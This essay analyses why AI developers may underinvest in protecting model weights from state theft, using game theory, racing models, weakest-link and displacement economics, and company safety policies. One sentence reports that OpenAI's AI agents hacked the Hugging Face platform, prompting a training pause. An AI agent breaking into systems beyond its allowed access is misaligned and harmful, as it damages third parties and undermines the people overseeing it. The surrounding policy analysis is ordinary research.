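Anderson's 2001 paper suggests why finding many more flaws might not reduce attacks. If a program has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which don't match his assumptions.) More searching helps little until the defender has found a large share of all the flaws. Mosk also offers a simpler explanation, that before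 the launch attackers had already largely developed the exploits they used in these months, so a benefit could still appear later.

The study does not show that the Glasswing firms had been underspending. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so Mosk measured what firms do with a powerful tool that someone else subsidises, which may differ from what they would do with their own money. The spillover also differs from the one in the AI case. Every Windows user benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, but if an AI developer puts its weights in a more secure building, outsiders benefit only if this prevents a theft that would have harmed them. The two cases overlap when a developer finds flaws in shared software while protecting itself, and reports them.

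### From ordinary companies to AI developers

The incentives that Anderson described should apply to any firm that can pass the losses from a breach to others, even a very rich one. The measured losses are much harder to apply to AI developers. Romanosky's figure of 0.4% of revenue comes from companies that mostly lost customer records or had their services disrupted, and such companies can usually keep operating. A developer's loss from stolen weights could be far larger or far smaller, depending on what the thief did with them.

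The evidence about mistakes may apply less to AI developers. Their leaders understand computers better than the average retailer's board does, and Cyentia's figures for the largest organisations give some reason to think that companies with enough money can reduce their risk. But people who can build software don't necessarily know how a foreign intelligence service works, and developers have had to hire people with that knowledge. A developer can outbid almost anyone for them. If it hires them from a rival or from government defences, its own security improves, but society's overall security may not.

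The incident data also mostly cover attackers other than states, since a successful theft by a state may never be recorded. Researchers can compare careful and careless firms across thousands of ordinary companies, but they cannot do the same for leading AI developers, because there are only a handful and no theft is publicly known. A list of the safeguards one developer considered and rejected, with their costs and expected effects, would be better evidence of underinvestment than another survey of security chiefs.

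## Competition and collective action among rival developers

Rivalry affects security mainly because strict security can slow research. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for guards and locked buildings, but it can't recover the time lost when its researchers work more slowly. The argument that rivalry lowers security spending, which is half of premise 3, therefore depends on how much strict security slows a developer and on what its competitors do in the meantime.

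### How strict security slows research

Limits on who can see the weights slow researchers, and so do other security measures. If a company divides its research into compartments, fewer people look at each problem, as Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from early 2025. A network with no internet connection keeps out remote intruders but delays researchers, who need a controlled route for every file they bring in. Vetting software causes similar delays because someone has to check each outside program and update before anyone can use it.

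Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a reported 30-day US review of new models, during which the models are kept in high-security environments and the developer's own employees have limited access to them. A company that uses its newest model for research could lose much of that help for a month.

Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If a developer with a three-month lead adopts measures that slow its research by 10%, and its rival changes nothing, the lead disappears after 30 months. If the measures slow research by 50%, it disappears after six. Brundage called a slowdown of that size "untenable" for a company, and said that annoyed researchers might all leave for a competitor. Most single measures slow research far less, so companies add them gradually and do as much as they think they can. He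 expected this to be too little to stop sophisticated states.

If all developers delayed together, as Aschenbrenner proposes, none would fall behind the others, although a foreign developer outside the arrangement would gain on them all. The difficulty is getting everyone to slow down together.

### Two games

Game theory describes this kind of problem by listing what each party gets from each combination of choices. Suppose two developers each decide whether to secure their model weights against states or save the money. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the developer.

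| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both secure | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one secures | 1 for the securer, 4 for the economiser | 1 for the securer, 3 for the economiser |
| Both economise | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if one developer invests in security, its rival gets a payoff of 4 by economising and 3 by investing. If the first developer economises, the rival gets 2 by economising and 1 by investing. Each developer does better by economising whatever the other does, so both economise and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both invested. Promising to invest doesn't change this, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

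Enforcement can solve the problem. A fine of more than one point for economising makes securing the better choice whatever the rival does. The developers could also enforce security themselves if they faced the same choice every year and each would economise permanently once the other had done so. Cheating would then gain a developer one point this year and lose it one point in every later year, which isn't worthwhile if each year's points count at least half as much as the previous year's. But this threat works only if the developers can see each other cheating.

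In the assurance game, a developer does better by securing if its rival secures (4 against 3) and by economising if its rival economises (2 against 1). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both secure and one where both economise, because in each case neither developer would gain by changing course alone. With these payoffs, a developer should secure if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

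No fine is needed here, but each developer needs good reason to believe the other will secure. A bare promise is weak evidence even in this game, because a developer that intends to economise still gets 3 instead of 2 if it persuades its rival to secure. An outside inspection would be more convincing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which presents an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes that description, warns against reading much into such payoff numbers beyond their order. The order determines whether the developers need enforcement or only assurance, but the 50% threshold depends on the exact numbers.

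Both games assume that the developers are better off if both invest in security. That could be false if nearly all the harm from a theft falls on outsiders. If each developer's payoff were 3 when both economised on security and only 2 when both invested, they would agree to economise, and trust and inspection would not help the public. The externality would remain, but the developers would have no collective-action problem. For rivalry to create one, each developer must lose something when the other's weights are stolen. This is plausible, since a thief that can build on one company's model can compete with both.

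### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, the temptation to cut corners depends on the number of teams and how much each minds losing. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

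Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, and so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When the teams do know everyone's capabilities, the best team wins, and it takes more risk the closer the second-best team is. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

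| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The model is about accidents, but we can apply it to security by treating the disaster as a theft of the winner's weights. It then probably overstates how careful developers would be, because a disaster in the model destroys everything the winner gained, while a developer might keep most of its business after a theft. If a theft took away only half the value of winning, then by the same reasoning two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1 would take no precautions.

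In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety work, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, much as in the prisoner's dilemma. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. When it is high, restraint is the only equilibrium.

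Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. More information helps here, unlike in the earlier finding that it raises the danger, because firms that can respond to what they see can deter each other. Neither result is about seeing a rival's security, which developers in the assurance game need to know about.

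Weight theft looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, because one theft would rarely end the profits of both the victim and its competitors. Fear of theft alone is therefore less likely to hold developers back than fear of a catastrophe that would ruin them all.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that people in a race respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on what their opponents did and on fear of falling behind. In the experiment, the risk fell on the player who took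 it, whereas much of the harm from weight theft would fall on others.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has described the problem more clearly than any other AI company. The September 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required stronger safeguards, including against theft, as models became more capable. It also committed Anthropic to pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

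Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses the same reasoning. The old policy promised safeguards regardless of what other developers did. But the overall risk depends on all developers, and if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

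The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, each developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security of roughly SL4. Its own plan is less definite. It will fund "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security, keep central logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for threats.

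Three further commitments depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay development if necessary.
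- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's commitment to match competitors would help in an assurance game. But if every developer made only this promise, none would have to move first, and all could keep economising on security. The commitment to delay when in the lead could break the deadlock, but it doesn't apply when a rival is only a few months behind. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

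Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of version 3.0 that it could put its existing safeguards in place alone at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" as an example. That judgement is weak support for declining to commit to the lower SL4 standard, and citing it here confuses a lack of technical knowledge with a lack of coordination. If nobody knows how to build a defence, agreement among competitors can help produce it only by paying for the research.

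In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real. They point out that the old policy set a high standard but already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. The new policy starts from a lower standard, which Anthropic may raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

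Critics reply that Anthropic is using competition to excuse a choice. Williams and Freund partly support this criticism, although they view the change fairly positively overall. They say Anthropic could, with relatively little sacrifice, have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of the most capable models. They also think Anthropic's own logic implies that it should push harder for regulation, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they would rather have an honest statement than a promise Anthropic would not keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since doing so could trigger a pause.

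Developers sometimes accept delays and lost sales without waiting for rivals. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added security controls after its AI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn 2026). Competition evidently leaves developers some room to choose, but a two-week pause after a public embarrassment is a much smaller sacrifice than working under SL4 restrictions for years.

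### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their safeguards depend on competitors before Anthropic's change. The newsletter AI Lab Watch quotes the clauses from their policies at the time.

OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It would also have to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer, but these could still be weak if the other developer had almost none.

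DeepMind went further and described its safeguards, which ranged from about SL2 to about SL4, as recommendations for the industry collectively. It said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. DeepMind's strongest measures were thus conditional from the start, as Anthropic's are now, whereas OpenAI started with a commitment and listed exceptions.

AI Lab Watch doubts that companies can rely on each other's policies, because a developer can't demonstrate its level of security even if it wants to, and its rivals will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. It also estimates that reaching SL5 would take a couple of years no matter how much a developer spent. A developer would therefore have to start spending long before it could know whether its rivals would do the same.

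### Whether assurance would be enough

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses from failing to cooperate, little to lose by cooperating alone, and little to gain by cheating. For security, the last two seem unlikely to hold when a developer leads by only a few months and strict measures slow its research. But Askell and colleagues caution that being first may not matter much, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In that case, a developer loses less by slowing its research.

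Developers say they want to cooperate. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and senior figures at Meta and Google DeepMind had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. One stated reason was to gain time to "develop security measures" (quoted in Reece, 2026). When Amodei called for an actual slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably (Karpf, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his call.

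A developer that planned to economise would also want its rivals to slow down, so these statements don't show which game the companies are playing. Willingness to accept inspection is better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they can verify a company's safety practices, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Six AI companies have also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

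Such inspections could supply the missing assurance if they covered defences against state attackers. An auditor could confirm that a developer met an agreed standard without publishing details that would help an attacker. But each auditor with access gives foreign intelligence services another person to bribe or impersonate.

Developers' incentives probably differ from one safeguard to another. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer will adopt moderately strong protection without waiting for its rivals. For measures that noticeably slow research, inspection might be enough to sustain cooperation if every leading developer would prefer to adopt them once the others did. A single developer determined to press ahead would undermine that arrangement, and one careless company could also expose the others to a thief using its stolen model. Rivalry therefore plausibly lowers spending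 on the most disruptive measures, though nobody has measured by how much. The evidence that it lowers spending on cheap measures is weak.

### Research that every developer could use

Developers could avoid some of this conflict by making security less disruptive, but each has too little reason to pay for the research. Suppose a $100 million project would find a way to protect weights that saves five developers $40 million each. Together they would save $200 million, but none would fund the project alone. If they split the cost equally, each would gain $20 million. But a developer that let the other four pay would gain the full $40 million, so each has a reason not to contribute.

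Brundage therefore wants governments and philanthropists to pay for some of this work. One priority is confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a computer is processing it. He reports that existing versions don't work at the scale of the largest models. The other is free, well-documented software that lets employees use and adapt a model without direct access to its weights. He argues that almost all work with models can be done this way, so protecting the weights need not slow most researchers.

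Success would change the payoffs in the games as well as the budget. In the assurance game, if the payoff for a developer that invests in security alone rose from 1 to above 2, investing would be the better choice whatever its rival did, and it would no longer need assurance that the rival would invest too.

Some joint work already exists, such as the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives competitors a place to share safety and security knowledge. CGTN (2026) reports that in June the president ordered US agencies to set up a voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry to find and fix software flaws. Fixing shared software helps every developer that uses it, but it doesn't protect against bribed employees or make isolated networks easier to work on.

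### Customers, recruits and competition law

Competition can also reward security. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. Recruits may also be less enthusiastic about practices that slow their work, and Brundage expects very strict security to drive researchers away.

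Governments are more likely than ordinary customers to demand strong protection for model weights, since they can inspect a supplier and have their own reasons to fear foreign spies. AI Lab Watch thinks strong security makes a company less competitive, but mentions becoming the US government's favoured supplier as a possible exception. Brundage suggests that governments consider confidential computing when they award contracts. A large enough contract could make it worthwhile for a developer to secure its weights even if its rivals did not.

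Developers that agree on security directly may run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. American courts usually judge joint research and technical standards by their effects on competition, but they treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal in itself. An agreement to share the cost of better hardware is therefore fairly easy to defend. A promise that nobody will train a larger model until everyone reaches SL4 is riskier, because it would delay products that customers want. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A government could require the same standard of every developer, which would remove the need for a private agreement and provide the enforcement that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

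## The least-secure developer and the diversion of attackers

The other half of premise 3 is that developers depend on one another. If three companies have similar models and a state needs only one, the state may still get what it wants from the third company even if the other two guard their weights well. But strong protection at one company can push attackers towards another, and in that case developers may spend too much on some kinds of security.

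### How separate defences combine

In 2004 Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguished three ways in which several parties' efforts can combine to protect something they share. The distinction comes from a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, and Varian illustrates it with city walls:

- **Total effort:** everyone works on the same wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work.
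- **Weakest link:** the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the lowest point.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

AI security has examples of all three. When several developers search the same open-source program for flaws, their efforts add up. If one developer finds a practical way to run the largest models on confidential hardware and shares it, the others don't need to find their own. Keeping a state from getting any leading model is closest to the weakest-link case, because the state succeeds if any one developer's security fails.

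Free riding is a problem in the total-effort and best-shot cases. Varian shows that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort while the others make none, and total effort is too low. In the weakest-link case, no party can free ride. Each matches the effort of the least careful party, since any more would be wasted. If all parties have the same costs and benefits, the best outcome they can reach by each acting in its own interest is also the best one for the group.

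Weakest-link security does not by itself make developers spend less than they would jointly choose, though they would still ignore the harm to outsiders. They can underspend when their costs differ. Suppose a safeguard works only if three developers all adopt it, and it is then worth $100 million to each. If it costs each of them $80 million, all three will adopt it. If it costs two of them $50 million each and the third $150 million, the third will refuse, and the others then have no reason to adopt it, even though the safeguard would bring the group $300 million for $250 million. The first two could solve this by together paying the third $60 million.

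Each new company with a leading model also gives a thief another target. Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, because the weakest of ten parties is usually weaker than the weakest of three.

### Three developers and one state

Security is not always a pure weakest-link problem when a thief needs only one model. Suppose three developers have equally good models. Two have a 0.9 chance of withstanding an attack by a state, the third has a 0.5 chance, and the outcomes are independent. If the state attacks all three, the chance that all of them withstand it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 40.5%, so the state has a 59.5% chance of getting at least one model. The table shows how nine more percentage points of protection would change this, and what happens if the state attacks only the weakest developer.

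| | State attacks all three | State attacks only the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Current protection | 59.5% | 50% |
| Nine more points at a strong developer | 55.5% | 50% |
| Nine more points at the weak developer | 52.2% | 41% |

Extra protection at a strong developer still helps when the state attacks every developer, but only about half as much, and it does nothing when the state attacks only the weakest. It would also do nothing if any attack good enough to beat a strong developer would beat the weakest one too.

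Raising the weak developer's chance of holding out by nine points is probably much cheaper than raising a strong developer's by the same amount. In the smooth breach function used earlier, with an initial risk of 50% for everyone, going from a 50% to a 59% chance of holding out costs about $22 million. Going from 90% to 99% costs an additional $4.5 billion, because it requires removing nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

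These results depend on the three models being equally useful to the thief. Suppose a state could do $90 billion of harm with either strong developer's model but only $10 billion with the weak developer's, and that a second stolen model would add nothing to the harm from the best one. If the state attacks all three developers, cutting the chance of theft by nine percentage points at one strong developer reduces the expected harm by $6.9 billion, while the same cut at the weak developer reduces it by only $0.7 billion. The cut at the weak developer would prevent at least as much harm only if its model could do at least 71% as much harm as a strong developer's.

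A state with the resources for only one attack might ignore the weak developer. If the state's gain is proportional to the harm, a 10% chance at a $90 billion model is worth more to the state than a 50% chance at a $10 billion one. With those odds, the state would prefer to attack the weak developer only if its model were worth more than a fifth as much as a leader's.

### Interdependent security and tipping

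One company's carelessness can also make security less worthwhile for the others. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) give the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' luggage but can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt or London.

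In their numerical example, an airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own passengers' luggage. If the other airline does not screen, a bomb also has a 10% chance of arriving on a bag transferred from that airline. A second bomb does no further damage, and screening costs 185. When the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, more than it costs. When the other airline does not, screening saves only 180, because one time in ten the airline would suffer the loss anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does, as in the assurance game between rival developers.

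The same thing can happen with model weights if a theft from one developer hurts them all. Suppose that once a state steals any of the three equally good models, its companies can compete with all three developers and cost each of them $10 billion. A $500 million safeguard would raise one strong developer's chance of resisting theft from 90% to 99%. The safeguard matters only if the other two developers also resist theft, which happens 45% of the time, so it is worth $405 million and the developer declines it. If the weak developer improved from 50% to 90%, the safeguard would be worth $729 million, and both strong developers would buy it.

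Economists call this tipping, where a change by one or a few parties leads the rest to follow. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group able to tip everyone else is also the cheapest to win over. In the example, a government would need to persuade or pay only the weak developer. The strong developers would also have good reason to help it, since its improvement would be worth about $3.2 billion to each of them.

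Tipping depends on how much a developer loses when someone steals a rival's model. A developer that loses customers only when its own weights leak will value a safeguard the same whatever its rivals do. A developer that suffers from its rivals' carelessness has fewer ways to protect itself than an airline. The Israeli airline El Al screens bags arriving from other carriers, but a developer's own security cannot stop a thief from using a rival's stolen model.

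### When security only moves the attack

These examples leave out the harm that better security at one developer can do to another through displacement, the shift of attacks from a better-protected target to a less-protected one. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) analyses displacement by separating precautions that a thief can see, such as iron bars on a window, from those a thief discovers only after breaking in, such as a safe.

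Visible precautions, such as bars, and hidden ones, such as safes, both reduce what a burglar who enters the house can take. Bars also send some burglars to a neighbour's house, which benefits the owner and harms the neighbour. If every house had a safe, burglary would pay less and be less common, but one household's safe barely changes what burglars can expect to gain, so the household ignores this general deterrence. Shavell concludes that homeowners acting alone buy fewer hidden precautions than they would agree on together, and may buy too many or too few visible ones.

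Diverting attackers can lead developers to overinvest in AI security despite a huge externality. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and a state can mount only one operation, which would succeed against either. A theft would cost the victim $10 billion and outsiders $90 billion. For $1 billion, a developer can buy a visible defence that makes it look like the harder target but would not stop the state. If one developer buys it, the state attacks the other, so the other buys it too and the state is again equally likely to attack either. The developers have spent $2 billion, and outsiders still lose $90 billion.

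If the defence had also stopped one attack in five, it would have saved society $20 billion for the same $2 billion cost. So a company overinvests only when a measure mostly moves attacks elsewhere and stops few of them. Moving an attack can even leave outsiders much better off, if the state turns to a company whose model could do only a tenth as much harm.

Shavell's measure of what is best for society doesn't suit model weights. He treats theft as a transfer from owner to thief and counts only the cost of precautions and the thieves' effort, so he finds that victims acting together would buy too much security. A stolen television is worth something to the thief and does no further damage, whereas a state could use a stolen model to attack a power grid. Shavell notes that if the stolen property counts as a social cost and the thieves' effort doesn't, the best level of security for society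 is the one victims would choose together. That standard is closer to the right one for model weights, once it includes outsiders' losses.

### What happened when cars had hidden trackers

The best-known evidence comes from Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. After a theft, the police or the company can switch it on and follow the signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one.

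Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack's effect on American cities. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the economic research organisation NBER, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after Lojack arrived. Other causes may have contributed to those falls. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three Lojacks installed in central cities prevented one theft a year. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often. In Los Angeles alone, the signals led them to 53 workshops that broke up stolen cars for parts.

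Thieves could not tell which cars had Lojack, so drivers without it also benefited, and the buyer received less than 10% of the total benefit. In the published version, *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt calculate that in high-crime areas the social benefit of one more Lojack was 15 times its cost. Buyers acting in their own interest would therefore install far too few.

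In Mexico the same device had a different effect. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied an agreement under which Ford fitted Lojack for free to new cars of certain models in four states. Ford's dealers advertised this heavily, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 thefts a year. But in states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or 22 a year, so about 18% of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere. In the one-third of those states closest to the programme, the risk rose by 156%.

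The study found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models. Gonzalez-Navarro's explanation is that much of the demand was for spare parts, which rarely fit other models. Thieves who could no longer easily steal a particular Ford model in Mexico City looked for the same model in the next state.

Even when the protection was visible, most of the thefts it prevented were not replaced by thefts elsewhere, and total thefts fell by about 97 a year. Hiding the protection also seems to have extended its effect to cars that no longer had it. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service and only 60% did, but nobody could tell from outside which cars still had it. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and still 44% lower in the second, possibly because thieves did not know that some owners had stopped paying.

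### Whether states behave like car thieves

A car thief has time to steal only so many cars, so one who avoids a protected car steals another. A major intelligence service may not have to choose between AI developers. On RAND's scale, SL4 is meant to stop operations that the top nations can carry out more than 100 times a year, and only a handful of companies have leading models. A state can attack all of them at this level, so better protection at one developer does not expose another to an attack it would otherwise have avoided. For such operations, the argument that diversion leads to overinvestment mostly fails.

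The argument is more plausible for the few top-priority operations that only SL5 is meant to stop. Such an operation may depend on a single secret software flaw or well-placed agent, and the state would have to choose where to use it. The Mexican results suggest it would look for a close substitute, here another developer with a similar model. A state that wanted the best hacking model in the world would gain little by stealing a much worse one.

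A state can also change what it steals. If the weights are too well guarded, it can go after the same developer's research secrets or train its own model on the developer's outputs. The Lojack studies found little sign that car thieves turned to other crimes, although the Mexican data on this were thin. But an intelligence service has more options than a car thief and wants more things.

Hidden security probably deters states less than it deters car thieves. Lojack led police to the thief and the workshop, but a foreign officer working from a government building at home has little reason to fear arrest. The state mainly risks losing a tool or an agent. If one developer's concealed monitoring catches a state using a previously unknown flaw in common software, and the developer reports the flaw, other developers gain protection they did not pay for, as other drivers did in Boston. Nobody has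 estimated this benefit for AI companies, and the 10% figure for car owners can't be applied to them.

### What developers have publicly promised

The least secure developer is hard to identify because companies reveal little about their defences. Measured ratings are public for OpenAI and Anthropic, but a comparison of more companies has to rely mainly on published policies.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 AI safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven included commitments to secure model weights, including those of Meta and xAI (the developer of the Grok models). Eight of the 12, including Meta's but not xAI's, set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

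The details of companies' security standards vary widely. Anthropic's 2025 standard covered most attackers but excluded some employees who could request access to systems that handle the weights, as well as state programmes that specifically target the company. AI Lab Watch considers the exclusion of employees serious, because many outsiders could get in by hacking one of them. OpenAI's standard did not specify which attackers it was meant to stop, and AI Lab Watch judged it to be about SL2 or slightly better.

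Meta has since weakened its wording. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger. In the matching sentence of the 2026 successor, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it promises only to carry out a list of measures. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 June 2026, draws on the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) presents alongside the companies' own policies, calls for "adequate cybersecurity protection" of models and physical infrastructure.

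The nonprofit Future of Life Institute also asks a panel of seven experts to grade the companies. The last column of the table gives the panel's grades for safety frameworks, from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Developer | Public position on security | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 standard excluded states that specifically target it; now recommends roughly SL4 for the industry once AI can automate AI research | B− |
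| OpenAI | 2025 standard named no attackers; a stricter one was still to come | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | About SL2 to SL4 in 2025, as recommendations for the industry | C |
| Meta | Weight security included; explicit promise to stop development gone from the matching sentence | C− |
| xAI | Draws on the EU code, which calls for "adequate" cybersecurity | D |

The grades cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks of every kind, so they are weak evidence about physical and network security. A company can write a poor policy and guard its weights well, or the reverse. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, before xAI's latest framework appeared. Still, it made a specific criticism of xAI: it found no procedure linking a breach of the company's risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

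### Whether the weakest developers have models worth stealing

Several of the low-graded companies are poor candidates for the weakest link because they give their models away, and a state has no reason to steal what it can download. DeepSeek, which has published no safety framework and received an F in that category, is one of the Chinese companies known for open models. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). It also planned to publish Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) described as its most advanced model on the market. A state might still want to steal a model that Meta had not yet released or had decided to keep.

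xAI is a more worrying case, because its published framework is the weakest of the five and its models may be dangerous. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that xAI, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has said its most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. These could substantially help extremists, but not states, which have experts of their own. A state would be more interested in hacking ability or help with AI research, and would compare xAI's models with those of the other developers, including the open ones.

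In the three-developer example, xAI would matter to a state with a single attempt if its model were worth more than a fifth as much as a leader's. It would be the best place for extra protection against a state that attacks everyone if its model could do at least about 71% as much harm as a leader's. Both thresholds depend on invented probabilities of theft, and nobody has published the real ones. A company that trails the leaders today could also have a model worth stealing within months, before it could reach SL5, which AI Lab Watch estimates would take a couple of years.

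## Security duties divided between developers and cloud providers

Developers depend on suppliers as well as on each other. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power in its data centres, controls many of the defences that matter against a state. But if a state stole a model from the provider's machines, the developer would bear most of the direct loss.

### Where the weights are

A chip must load a model's weights to run it, so a developer needs a copy wherever it trains or serves the model. In May 2025, Thiergart said researchers' laptops sometimes held copies too, though she expected developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

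A developer may run its models in a data center that it owns or leases, or rent a cloud provider's machines and run its own software on them. It may also give a copy of a model to a cloud platform, which serves the model to its customers. According to the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock platform, Amazon copies each model into accounts that Amazon operates and the model's developer can't access.

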